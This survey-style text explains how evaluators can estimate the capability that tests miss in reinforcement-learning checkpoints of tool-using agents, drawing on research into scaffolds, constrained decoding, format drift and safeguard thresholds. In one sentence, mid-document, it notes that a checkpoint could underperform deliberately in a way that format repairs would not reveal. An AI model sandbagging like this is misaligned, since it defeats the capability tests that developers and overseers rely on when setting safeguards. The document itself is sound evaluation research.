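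Calls that the checkpoint wrote correctly may need repair too, because the scaffold can alter them. Yang and colleagues, who used replay to show that Claude Code altered shell commands, found that all ten scaffolds they measured altered some calls. Their repair program corrects the first step in the call's route that changes its text, and it recovered 79.2% of the failures in which a call had changed. They warn that the scaffold's permission rules must still be applied to the original call. If the rules were applied only to a rewritten version, a forbidden command might get past them, which would be a serious fault in a test of an unreleased model.

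A better error message uses one of the checkpoint's turns but lets it correct itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which external validators checked an agent's proposed actions. When the feedback listed the permitted alternatives, one model repaired 36 of 50 tasks instead of 14. Many agent frameworks already have handlers for failed calls. Google's, for example, retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance on what went wrong. But the same paper's October 2026 survey found no controlled evaluation of these handlers, so their value for a checkpoint is unknown. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested recovery on 6,800 tasks with deliberately injected faults. Methods that used the tool schema helped with particular faults, but overall success stayed limited when the faults included authorization problems and hard failures.

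An error message that names a missing argument only repeats the schema already in the prompt, but one that lists the actions that would work at that moment gives away part of the task.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding makes malformed calls impossible, with little overhead per checkpoint. Each time the model chooses a token, the decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. After `{"command":`, for instance, the model might be able to write only a space or a quotation mark. But the evaluator needs control of the server that generates the text, which an outsider using a company's interface may not have.

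A constrained call can still be wrong. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), constrained decoding stopped Qwen2.5 models from inventing functions, but without prior reasoning, the 1.5B model still chose the wrong existing function in 24.5% of cases and the 7B model in 9.5%. A capability test should record such errors, so leaving them in does no harm.

Forcing a model to call a tool it doesn't need is a bigger problem. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that constrained decoding raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, mostly by removing format errors. On another, it cut Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%. The permitted answers included "None", but the restriction probably still pushed the model towards naming a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that a fixed list of tool names is most likely to remove the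 option of calling no tool. Without that option, an agent may be unable to finish. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests that constraints can also stop a model from calling tools. If the final answer must follow a schema while tools are available, the filter may block the tokens that begin a tool call.

Researchers disagree about whether the filter makes models reason worse. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a rigid schema can leave a small model no room for intermediate steps, so it gives a wrong answer in a valid format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that filtering does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Both can be true if the harm comes from asking for the rigid format rather than enforcing it. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by letting the checkpoint reason freely and switching on the filter only after it opens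 a tool call. The checkpoint still decides when to act and when to stop.

*Constrained Decoding* also distinguishes three kinds of constraint, which help the model to different degrees. Format constraints fix only the syntax, validity constraints remove answers that the task's structure rules out, and reasoning constraints force the model through particular steps. A filter that permits only existing file names is a validity constraint, and it would correct a checkpoint that was wrong about what the repository contains. Only format constraints add no task knowledge to a capability test.

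### Worked examples and translation layers

A worked example in the prompt shows a complete tool call, its result and the next call. It adds perhaps a few hundred tokens to the context and needs no new software, but a checkpoint may not follow it. An example that counts the lines in a file shows the syntax, while one that solves a task like those in the test also shows the method. Scores stay comparable if the evaluator gives every checkpoint the same example, unrelated to the test tasks.

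A translation layer is software between the checkpoint and the scaffold that presents the scaffold's tools in the format used during training, so the checkpoint doesn't have to learn anything new. In the ALFWorld experiment with merged tools, the checkpoint could have kept writing `Go("drawer 1")` while the layer converted it to `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. A developer writes the layer once for each pair of formats and updates it only if one of them changes. The layer adds no task knowledge if every tool has an exact counterpart. If the production scaffold has a tool with no counterpart, such as one that starts subagents, the checkpoint can't use it, and the test omits whatever the tool would have contributed.

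The layer also has to translate what the model reads, because small changes there can be just as damaging. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on three simple web tasks, such as ticking the right checkboxes. At each step the model saw the state of the page and a menu of actions labelled with one-letter codes, and answered with a letter. It solved 85.0% of 576 test tasks. Success fell to 19.2% when the team reversed the order of the input fields without changing their contents, and to between 57.1% and 68.2% when they reassigned the letters. Printing the menu as a list did no harm. The tasks were small enough to solve exactly, so the team could confirm that the best action was the same in every version. The model was small and had trained on a single layout, so a frontier checkpoint is probably less fragile.

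### Searching for a scaffold

An evaluator can also look for the scaffold in which a particular checkpoint does best. The simplest way is to try several existing scaffolds. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to build a new scaffold. They first ran Qwen3.5-9B on training tasks in a minimal scaffold with one bash tool. Analysis agents studied the failed runs and proposed tools, written instructions, notes on common mistakes, and rules that trigger when the model is about to make one. Another agent merged the proposals into one scaffold, and the model retried the failed tasks. The team did this for three rounds.

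They tested the evolved scaffold on held-out tasks in three areas: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps (the AppWorld benchmark), and working out which molecules could react to make a given product. The model's average success rate was 23.3% in the minimal scaffold, 41.7% in the evolved one, 15.9% in Claude Code, and 20.5% in another general-purpose scaffold. Ye and colleagues think a 9B model handles large sets of generic tools badly.

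Some of the gain came from task knowledge in the scaffold. On the chemistry tasks, where success rose from 12% to 38%, the evolved scaffold contained information about reactions and code to check molecular structures. The 38% is a fair estimate of what a chemist who supplied such material could get from the model, but a much weaker measure of what the model knows. An evaluator should therefore report a score from such a scaffold separately from one that only repairs the format.

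A search like this takes hundreds of runs for each checkpoint, plus a strong model to study the failures, but evaluators may be able to reuse the resulting scaffold with other models. Ye and colleagues tested two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the scaffolds evolved for Qwen3.5-9B. Averaged over both models and the three benchmarks, the success rate was 68.6% in the minimal scaffold and 78.1% in the evolved ones.

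They also tried replacing the scaffold's code with a reviewing agent. A second copy of the same model read each response before it ran, consulted guidance adapted from the evolved scaffold, and either approved the response or replaced it. This raised the average to 81.1%, 3 points above the coded scaffold, although half of that lead came from DeepSeek on spreadsheets. Without the guidance, the reviewing agent reached only 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the guidance and not from the review itself.

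A reviewing agent could easily lower an early checkpoint's score. Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest model tested with a reviewer, solved 48% of the chemistry tasks in the evolved scaffold but 36% with a copy of itself as reviewer. A stronger reviewer might do better, but the score would then partly reflect the reviewer's skill.

### A short supervised run on format

Changing the weights takes more work than changing the scaffold, because each checkpoint needs its own training run and a check for side effects. For a supervised run on format alone, the evaluator briefly trains the model on transcripts with correct tool calls. Ye and colleagues made two passes over 282 to 500 transcripts per benchmark. They trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), which leaves the original checkpoint intact.

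The source of the transcripts largely decides what the model learns. In related experiments, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on transcripts from several sources and tested it in the minimal scaffold:

| Training transcripts | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's runs | 20.0% | 32.1% | 12.0% |
| The model's own successful runs | 31.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |

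Transcripts from a much stronger model helped little and sometimes hurt. Transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the evolved scaffold were even worse. They left the 9B model at 3% on chemistry because it kept calling tools that existed only in that scaffold.

Ye and colleagues consider the model's own successes a weak source to learn from because they mostly reinforce what it can already do. This is an advantage for an evaluator, because the transcripts contain only solutions that the model found itself. The jump on AppWorld suggests that the model often had the skill but used it unreliably. Some of the gain may come from knowledge of the apps, because the training tasks were similar to the test tasks.

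A checkpoint that never succeeds in the scaffold gives RL nothing to reinforce. In *MODHARNESS-RL*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5B model won none of its ALFWorld training games, so they first gave it nine supervised steps on 288 games won by a rule-based expert. RL could then proceed, but the games showed complete solutions, so this was more than training on format. An evaluator who wants to teach only the format could instead use trivial tasks unrelated to the test, such as listing a folder or copying a file. The evaluator could then ask the tuned and untuned checkpoints to solve test problems in plain text, without tools. A higher score for the tuned checkpoint would mean that the training had taught more than format.

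### A short RL run in the target scaffold

RL inside the target scaffold lets the checkpoint learn the format, when to make calls and the rule for finishing, all at the same time. It can work quickly, as it did for the 4B Qwen model in Codex, but the extra training in ALFWorld closed only part of the gap. It also costs the most, and it makes adaptation to the scaffold hardest to separate from learning the task, because the reward is for solving problems.

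Mu and colleagues included the necessary control. They started from the web model described above, which had learned to make one click per decision. A new scaffold let it make two clicks at once. They trained one copy of the model for 1,024 more updates in the new scaffold and another for the same number in the old one.

| Model | Success with single clicks | Success with paired clicks |
|---|---|---|
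| Original checkpoint | 85.1% | 72.9% |
| After more training with single clicks | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| After more training with paired clicks | 78.3% | 88.2% |

The original checkpoint did worse in the new scaffold, so an evaluator who tested only that checkpoint would have rejected the scaffold. The adapted checkpoint got the best result in the table in the new scaffold. More training in the old scaffold didn't help there, so the gain came from adapting to the paired clicks and not simply from extra practice. The adapted checkpoint also lost almost 7 points in the old scaffold, so an evaluator should treat it as a separate model and keep the original.

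Mu and colleagues explain the reversal with an exact identity. They score a model by its return, which is its reward for success, discounted for each extra decision, minus a penalty for departing from the base model's behavior. The return equals the scaffold's ceiling, the best return that any weights could reach in it, minus the mismatch, which is the return this model loses by choosing worse actions. Allowing paired clicks raised the ceiling from 0.438 to 0.450 but also raised the original checkpoint's mismatch from 0.015 to 0.137, so the return fell from 0.423 to 0.313. Training in a fixed scaffold can change only the mismatch. Adaptation cut it to 0.019, and the return rose to 0.431.

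The team repeated the adaptation for nine moves between six scaffolds. Every move had lowered the unadapted model's return. Seven moves were to a scaffold with a higher ceiling, and after adaptation all seven gave a better return than the original pairing. The other two were to a scaffold with a lower ceiling and gave no gain. The size of the initial loss barely predicted the gain. Two moves each lowered the return by about 0.004 at first, but after adaptation one had a gain of 0.085 and the other had none.

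Each training run needed only one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, because the model was small and the team could calculate the training signal exactly instead of estimating it from sampled attempts. A large coding model would need far more computing power.

### Methods that change the scaffold and the weights together

Several 2026 methods adapt the scaffold while training the model. ModHarness-RL keeps the tools and call format fixed and changes two sets of small programs. The first set shortens old tool results to fit the context. A language model writes these programs before training, and they stay the same afterward. The second set detects particular mistakes, such as repeating a failed call, and adds a line of guidance only when one occurs.

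The guidance programs change every ten RL steps in four stages:

1. GPT-5-mini reads recent tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. It proposes a program to detect each mistake, with guidance to correct it.
2. The software runs each detector over every stored attempt since training began, which shows whether the mistake is becoming rarer.
3. A judge, also GPT-5-mini, accepts guidance for mistakes that are steady or growing, waits if the trend is unclear, and rejects it if the mistake is disappearing without help.
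4. The accepted guidance goes into use only if it raises the current model's score on held-out training tasks.

He et al. tested this mainly on finding the code in a repository that needs fixing. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well the named files, modules and functions or classes matched the correct ones. With ample context, ModHarness-RL raised the score from 0.361 to 0.424 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.403 to 0.460 for Qwen3-8B, compared with the same RL in a fixed scaffold. When they trained first and then adapted the scaffold to the final model, every score was lower than with ModHarness-RL. One score was 0.290, well below the fixed scaffold's 0.361, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

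The second stage may be the most useful for checkpoint testing. Running a detector over old transcripts needs no new model calls, so a developer could plot how often each formatting error occurs at every checkpoint. The adapted scores aren't directly comparable across checkpoints, because each checkpoint may have run with different guidance.

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between repairing the scaffold and fine-tuning the model. It uses a language model to sort failures into five kinds of scaffold fault, such as an unclear prompt or a wrong tool schema, and a sixth category for model errors. It proposes small edits to fix the scaffold faults and keeps an edit only if it improves the tasks that showed the fault without harming other tasks. Then it fine-tunes the model on successful transcripts from the improved scaffold and repeats the cycle.

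Two Qwen3 models with a Python tool averaged 54.2% on three sets of competition mathematics problems in a scaffold designed by people. Automatic repairs to the scaffold, with no change to the weights, raised the average by only about 4 points, to 58.5%. It rose to 73.5% after the first round of fine-tuning and 78.9% after the second.

Even the 58.5% may be too high. In a separate run of more than 200 hours, the method tuned the 8B model's scaffold directly on AIME 2024, one of the three test sets, and reached 63.3% with a majority vote over six attempts. The results table lists the same score for that model on AIME 2024 before fine-tuning, so the listed score may come from a scaffold selected on the test problems.

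Harness-Zero also trains the scaffold's guidance into the model's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol used the evolved guidance to review and correct Qwen3.5-9B's responses, and Qwen then trained on the corrected runs. Its average success in the minimal scaffold alone rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly more than the untrained model had reached in the evolved scaffold. The share of this gain that came from elicitation varied greatly between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 94% of the tokens in the chemistry training data and 13% in AppWorld's. The chemistry gain, from 12% to 30%, therefore looks like teaching, while the AppWorld gain, from 26.8% to 58.9%, draws more on abilities the model already had.

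### Why evaluators should run both

A fixed scaffold keeps checkpoints comparable. If the prompt, tools and limits never change, a higher score at the next checkpoint comes from the weights or from chance, though it may reflect better use of the scaffold instead of better skill. Adapting the scaffold to each checkpoint gives a score closer to the best it can reach, which matters more for a decision about safeguards. But if one checkpoint gets three rounds of scaffold search and the next gets one, the difference between their scores partly reflects the evaluator's effort.

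Suppose an early checkpoint scores 40% in the fixed scaffold and 55% after adaptation, while a later one scores 52% and 57%. The fixed scores suggest rapid progress, but the adapted scores show that the early checkpoint already had most of the ability. If the developer required stronger safeguards at 54%, the fixed scores would not trigger them at either checkpoint, even though both adapted scores exceed 54%. Reporting only the adapted scores would hide how much easier the model had become to use in the fixed scaffold, which also affects risk.

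Mu and colleagues recommend reporting the scaffold's ceiling alongside the score and testing several checkpoints in each scaffold. Nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly for a real coding agent, so they used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, as a stand-in for the best possible one. They estimated the ceiling and mismatch for Qwen3.5-9B in each of five coding scaffolds using three tasks, then compared the estimates with the model's success rate on all 39 tasks of a small command-line benchmark. Ranking the scaffolds by ceiling minus mismatch gave the same order as ranking them by success rate, which ranged from 64.1% in Terminus-2 to 47.9% in DeepAgents. The top two scaffolds' estimates were almost identical, at 0.297 and 0.296, so part of the agreement may be luck. The estimates could be more useful for deciding where to spend effort, since a scaffold with a high ceiling and a large mismatch,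 as mini-SWE-agent had for this model, is a good candidate for adaptation.

An evaluator with a limited budget could test every checkpoint in the fixed scaffold and adapt only at a few, or only when the fixed score nears a threshold or the share of valid calls drops. Each adaptation should get the same number of search rounds and training steps, and the final test should exclude the tasks used to choose it. The evaluator could then report the scores in the fixed scaffold, after format repairs, and with task guidance or further training. If adaptation lowers the score, as Claude Code did for the 9B model, the fixed result remains the better estimate.

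## Estimating how much capability the test misses

If a repair raises a checkpoint's score, the original test missed some of what the checkpoint could do. To put a number on this elicitation gap, let M(t,s) be the measured score of checkpoint t in scaffold s, and let C(t) be the best score that anyone could get from that checkpoint under a stated elicitation budget. The gap is

G(t,s) = C(t) − M(t,s)

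C depends only on the checkpoint and the budget, so the same checkpoint has a different gap in each scaffold.

### Why C can only be bounded

C has no fixed value without a stated budget. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there is always some way to improve a model's score, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the capability was elicited is a claim about only one test configuration.

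A useful budget specifies staff time, computing power, the number of attempts per task, and whether the evaluator may change the weights. The number of attempts can matter a great deal. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled the pre-RL model 64 times on each. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time, but every problem had at least one correct answer among its 64 samples. With 64 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, the pre-RL model could already solve all 29. An attacker trying to break into a server can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so a budget of many attempts is realistic there. Someone who can't check the answers gains much less from extra attempts.

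The amount of training an evaluator may do on a checkpoint needs a tight limit. Without one, they could finish the RL run, and C would become the skill of the final model. For a checkpoint in the middle of a run, the allowance should be small compared with the amount of training between it and the next checkpoint.

The budget should also match the kind of malicious user the developer is worried about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A developer may therefore want one value of C for a lone user with a prompt and another for a well-funded group that has stolen the weights.

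Even with a fixed budget, nobody can observe C, the highest success rate of any set-up the budget allows, because an evaluator can try only some of those set-ups. Every elicitation attempt is one of them, so its true success rate is at most C. Suppose a checkpoint's true success rate is 35% in the production scaffold, 44% with a new prompt and 48% in a simpler scaffold. Then C is at least 48% and the gap is at least 13 points. Another attempt with a rate of 41% would leave that minimum unchanged, while one with a rate of 53% would raise it to 18 points. More attempts can raise the minimum, but they can't rule out a larger gap.

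This makes a small reported gap hard to interpret. A team that stops after its first test will report a gap of zero, and a careful team that tries 20 set-ups will report a larger one for the same checkpoint. The number of set-ups tried is therefore part of the result. (The winning set-up also needs a rerun on new tasks, as the best of several scaffolds does.)

### Splitting the gap into parts

A single number doesn't tell the developer what to fix. The causes discussed in earlier sections give four parts:

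- Format errors: the checkpoint knows the scaffold's call format but breaks it, for instance by leaving a tag open.
- Missing tool conventions: the checkpoint never learned the scaffold's tools, so it calls others or none.
- Scaffold mismatch: the calls run, but the prompt, context limits or stopping rule suit a different model.
- Everything else: this includes a weak task prompt, too few attempts, too little reasoning and refusals.

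A checkpoint could also underperform deliberately. That loss would fall in the "everything else" category, and the repairs for the other three categories would not reveal it.

To measure the first three parts separately, the evaluator needs a repair for each. The forgiving parser and the translation layer described earlier handle format and tools. For the mismatch, the evaluator can substitute the training scaffold's prompt, context limits and stopping rule. The evaluator builds all three repairs on a separate set of tasks, then freezes them. The checkpoint, test tasks, scorer, token limit and number of attempts stay the same in every run. Turning each repair on or off gives eight set-ups to run.

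These scores are invented to show the calculation:

| Repairs switched on | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Format | 30% |
| Tools | 25% |
| Scaffold settings | 26% |
| Format and tools | 39% |
| Format and settings | 35% |
| Tools and settings | 31% |
| All three | 45% |

Together, the repairs recover 23 points, but how much each one contributes depends on the order. Adding format, then tools, then settings gives 8, 9 and 6 points. In the reverse order, settings add 4, tools add 5 and format adds 14. The format repair does little for a run that would also have failed on an unknown edit tool, so it looks weak until the tool repair is in place. A developer who ran only the four set-ups of one order might work on the wrong problem.

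With all eight scores, the evaluator can average each repair's contribution over the six possible orders of making the repairs. In this example, format accounts for about 11 points, tools for about 7 and settings for about 5. It is useful to report the range as well as the average, because format's contribution varies from 8 to 14 points depending on the order, which shows how strongly the causes overlap.

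The evaluator then spends the rest of the budget on the fully repaired set-up, trying other prompts, more attempts and higher reasoning settings. If that raises the score to 49% on tasks not used for tuning, the remaining causes account for at least 4 points of the gap, and the whole gap is at least 27 points. Only this last part has no upper limit, because it includes gains from anything the evaluator didn't try.

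Running a finished model through the same eight set-ups is a useful control. If the repairs also raise its score by 20 points, the production scaffold is poor, and the checkpoint's gap has little to do with incomplete training.

#### Measuring format loss without new runs

For tests that score one final answer, an evaluator can measure format loss on stored outputs. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) did this for pairs of released models, each a base model and its RL-trained version. Many public answer extractors, which are programs that find a model's answer in its text, look for the answer inside a box, a typesetting command common in mathematics. Lyu scored the same outputs with those extractors and with one that also reads answers stated in plain text.

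In one case, the base model ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the RL model ended with the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first reply wrong and the second right. Over 500 science questions, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with a more flexible one applied to the same text, so the other 20.8 points came from answer format.

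Lyu's rules for scoring replies fairly a second time would also suit checkpoints. The flexible extractor counts an unreadable reply as wrong instead of dropping it, since dropping replies to hard questions would inflate the measured accuracy. Lyu also pools only comparisons in which the extractor can read at least half of each model's replies and the share it can read differs by no more than 20 percentage points between the models. Otherwise the extractor may favour one model.

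Even the flexible extractor missed some answers. With another public extractor, the measured gain on the same 500 questions was only 1.0 point, because that extractor also picked up base-model answers written on their own line. The base model was better than its score under the flexible extractor indicated, just as a further elicitation attempt can raise the lower bound on C.

When an agent scaffold rejects a tool call, every later turn differs from what would have happened if the call had run. An evaluator can use stored transcripts to count the runs that contain a repairable call, but has to run the checkpoint again with those calls repaired to find out how many of those runs would have succeeded.

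### How a changing gap distorts the trend

A gap that stays the same from one checkpoint to the next lowers every score equally and leaves the trend intact. The trouble starts when the gap changes, because the change in the measured score is the change in C minus the change in G. Here is an invented example of each direction, with "loss" meaning the gap:

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
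|---|---|---|---|
| True skill | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Loss while the model is learning the format | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Measured score | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Loss while the format is drifting away | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| Measured score | 35 | 30 | −5 |

Skill rises by 10 points in both cases, but the test score rises by 25 points when the model is also learning the scaffold's format and falls by 5 when RL is moving the model away from that format.

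Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards once true skill reaches 45, and that skill and loss change steadily between the two checkpoints. Skill reaches 45 halfway, when the measured score is 32.5 in both cases. With format learning, the measured score reaches 45 only at the later checkpoint, so the safeguards arrive late. With drift, the measured score never reaches 45, and anyone watching it would conclude that the risk was falling.

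Format learning also distorts forecasts. A developer who expects another 25-point rise will forecast a score of 70 at the next checkpoint. If skill adds another 10 points and the remaining format loss disappears, the score will be 60. The overestimate errs towards caution, but a developer who has learned to attribute early jumps to format learning may dismiss a real gain in skill.

The usual remedy is a safety margin, but a margin calibrated at one checkpoint can be wrong at the next. In the drift case, a developer who measured a loss of 5 points early on would set the alarm at a measured score of 40. The later checkpoint would score 30 and not trigger the alarm, despite a true skill of 50. In the format-learning case, adding a margin of 20 would give an estimate of 65 for the later checkpoint, 15 points too high.

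#### Measured examples

Similar distortions appear in experiments on mathematics answers. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, compared small models before and after 100 steps of RL with GRPO. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs. A strict reader accepted only answers in that place, while a lenient one fell back on the last number in the reply. The change in the strict score equals the change in the lenient score plus the amount by which the gap between the two scores narrowed. This is the trend formula above, with the lenient score in place of C.

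Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, but its lenient score rose by only 4.6 points. The 7B version's strict score rose from 77.7% to 91.6%, while its lenient score did not improve. OLMo 2, an open model of the same size, gained about 20 points on the strict score and about 4 on the lenient score in each of three runs.

Rewording the prompt raised the untrained 1.5B model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and adding one worked example raised it to 55.5%. With the same prompts before and after training, the measured gain from RL was 20 and 17 points, respectively, instead of 64. Nearly all of this difference came from testing the untrained model better, since the trained model's score barely changed.

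Lenient readers can make mistakes too, so Chang and colleagues asked two people to judge 625 replies from three settings without knowing which model had written them. For the 1.5B model, their judgements put the true gain between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear answers were counted. Sampling uncertainty was much larger, from −27 to +30 points, so the judgements don't prove that the model improved, but they do show that the strict score exaggerated any improvement by at least 34 points.

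Chang and colleagues also found drift in the other direction. Before RL, a Qwen2.5-7B model gave its answer after the hash signs, as asked, in 95.45% of replies. They then rewarded it for boxed answers instead and asked for hash signs again. In four of five training runs, the share fell by 35 to 74 points, and most of the noncompliant replies used the box. In the fifth run, it rose by 2.5 points. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who had measured the drift in one run could have been badly wrong about another.

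After training, one of the box-trained models scored 10.4 points lower on a set of 500 harder problems under the strict reader. Under a reader that accepts either format, it scored 0.8 points higher, which is well within the margin of error. An evaluator with only the strict score would have reported that RL had made the model worse at mathematics.

The share of a gain that comes from formatting also depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints and tracked features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable patterns in text. RL mainly strengthened features for layout, such as step breaks and mathematical delimiters. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. Over another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy with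 formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also ended at 40.8%, so formatting errors were no longer lowering the model's score. If larger models behave similarly, the first few checkpoints of a run distort the trend most.

Adding the strengthened features directly to the untrained model's activity, without any RL, raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level that short RL had reached. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed only modestly, so the untrained model could already work out those answers.

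Lyu's results rule out subtracting a standard correction for format from every trend. Across four pairs of 7B models, 82% of the gain that public extractors reported on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from format. For a 32B pair trained with a different RL recipe, the figure was 2.1%, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. A different prompt cut the share for one of the 7B pairs from 88% to 31%. In a trial with a Llama model, RL moved answers out of the places that the flexible extractor read, and the extractor reported a 19-point loss. Lyu tested only base models and their finished RL versions, so these figures don't cover the checkpoints in between.

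### What evaluators have measured on agents

The studies above measured answers to questions. METR published the best-known early measurement on agents in March 2024. It wanted to know how much capability it might miss by testing a model without improving it further. It tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including hacking exercises, building web servers, research questions and estimation problems. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, more than the agents could use productively.

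The raw pretrained GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold with only a Python tool and a bash tool. The June 2023 release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30% in almost the same scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the last version of the scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. This version solved 38% of the tasks, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

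If the budget includes competent post-training, the raw model's score in the basic scaffold was about 25 points too low. METR compared this gap to a generation of progress, since post-training added about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. However, METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompt, and a better prompt might have closed part of the gap without any training.

*Frontier Lag* describes METR's 2024 work as finding that elicitation mattered much more than the choice of model version. If it means this study, the description overstates the result. Post-training and the model upgrade had similar effects, and METR's own scaffold work added much less than either.

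METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's agent skills dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it well for agency. This is the study's most reassuring finding, but it doesn't cover a checkpoint early in RL, which hasn't yet had that fine-tuning. All the models in the study except the raw GPT-4 were finished releases.

#### Evidence from transcripts

More recent work looks for signs of lost capability in agent transcripts. In October 2025, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reported on nine publicly released models from two developers, which AISI did not name. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts. The agent had five tools, including one for submitting the answer. If a reply contained no tool call, the scaffold prompted the model to continue.

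Three older models from one developer called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. They wrote long summaries, asked the user for help or declared the task impossible. Another model refused in about 30% of its attempts and kept sending its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not tell whether this model could solve the tasks it had declined to try.

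Very few calls failed to parse, so format errors accounted for almost none of these problems. Most of the problems would fall under "everything else", or under scaffold mismatch if a different instruction to continue would have helped. AISI says its data don't show which of them would respond to a new prompt or a different scaffold. A transcript review can count the runs with a suspicious feature, but measuring how many points that feature took off the score requires a new test with the feature removed.

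The two newest models, one from each developer, almost never gave up, and they solved 55% of the tasks at least once. This suggests that finished models have been getting easier to test. But all nine models were finished releases, so the study doesn't show how such behaviour develops during training.

#### Protocols for elicitation

AISI has also tried to make elicitation depend less on individual researchers' skill. Under its protocol, researchers set a baseline, decide on the analysis, run a pilot, and keep tuning data separate from test data. They must also fix egregious failures before drawing conclusions and report experiments that did not help. Those reports matter for estimating C because they are the only evidence that a small gap reflects a real search. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques give about the same benefit as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

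The most detailed public guidance on splitting tasks between tuning and testing is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test set that nobody looks at beforehand. It describes tuning on the final test set as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are only a starting point, because a small benchmark can leave too few tasks for a precise final score. With 60 tasks, the final set would have 12 to 18, and each task would change the score by 6 to 8 points.

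This rule is harder to follow when testing a series of checkpoints. If an evaluator sees the final score for one checkpoint and changes the scaffold before testing the next, the final set has influenced the tuning. After ten checkpoints, the final set may be little better than a second tuning set. To avoid this, the evaluator could keep several final sets and retire them one at a time, or freeze the tuning method before the run starts.

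The network's guidance on comparisons fits checkpoints better. Evaluators should always score outputs the same way, but they may use different prompts and settings for different models if they want each model's best performance. Testing in a fixed scaffold differs from testing in an adapted one in the same way.

The network also advises comparing results with the developer's published scores to find out whether a server is running a model badly, for example with the wrong chat template. This check doesn't work for checkpoints, because they have no published scores. The nearest substitute is the checkpoint's score in the scaffold it trained in, which the developer can usually read from the training logs.

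Both protocols are written for finished models and define elicitation as something evaluators do after training. The network excludes agent evaluations from its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

### Do the results carry over to checkpoints?

Each part of the gap needs its own estimate. A better task prompt, more attempts or more reasoning time probably helps a checkpoint about as much as it helps a finished model, because the benefit depends on the model's skill and not on its knowledge of one scaffold. Studies of finished models are therefore a reasonable guide to these gains, at least for checkpoints that already work as agents.

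Gaps measured on finished models usually understate how much capability a checkpoint loses to format errors and unfamiliar tool conventions. A finished model has had all of training to learn the formats and conventions, so studies find little left to recover. In AISI's transcripts, hardly any calls failed to parse. A checkpoint can lose far more, as the 4B Qwen model did in Codex before it trained in that scaffold. A released model's gap is best treated as a minimum for early checkpoints from the same run, and as a fair estimate only for the last few before release.

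Format loss may be small throughout a frontier run, because most tool calls use JSON or XML, which large developers usually teach before RL begins. Chang and colleagues trained OLMo 2 with answers in these two formats, which it already produced correctly more than 97% of the time. Training with one format changed how well it used the other by less than one point. But the Qwen model that drifted towards boxes also started high, at 95%, so a good start doesn't guarantee that a model will keep a format that RL has stopped rewarding.

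Scaffold mismatch could shrink or grow during RL, depending on whether the checkpoint trains in the production scaffold. Results from finished models can't show which happens, because they only measure the mismatch at the end of training.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of G for a series of RL checkpoints from a large model in a production scaffold. Among the closest studies, Chang and colleagues compared two points in training and Du and colleagues compared 13, but both used mathematics answers and models of at most 7 billion parameters. The image-cropping study described earlier tested 21 checkpoints with and without a tool, but the tool only enlarged parts of a picture. Xu and colleagues used real coding scaffolds, but reported scores only before and after training.

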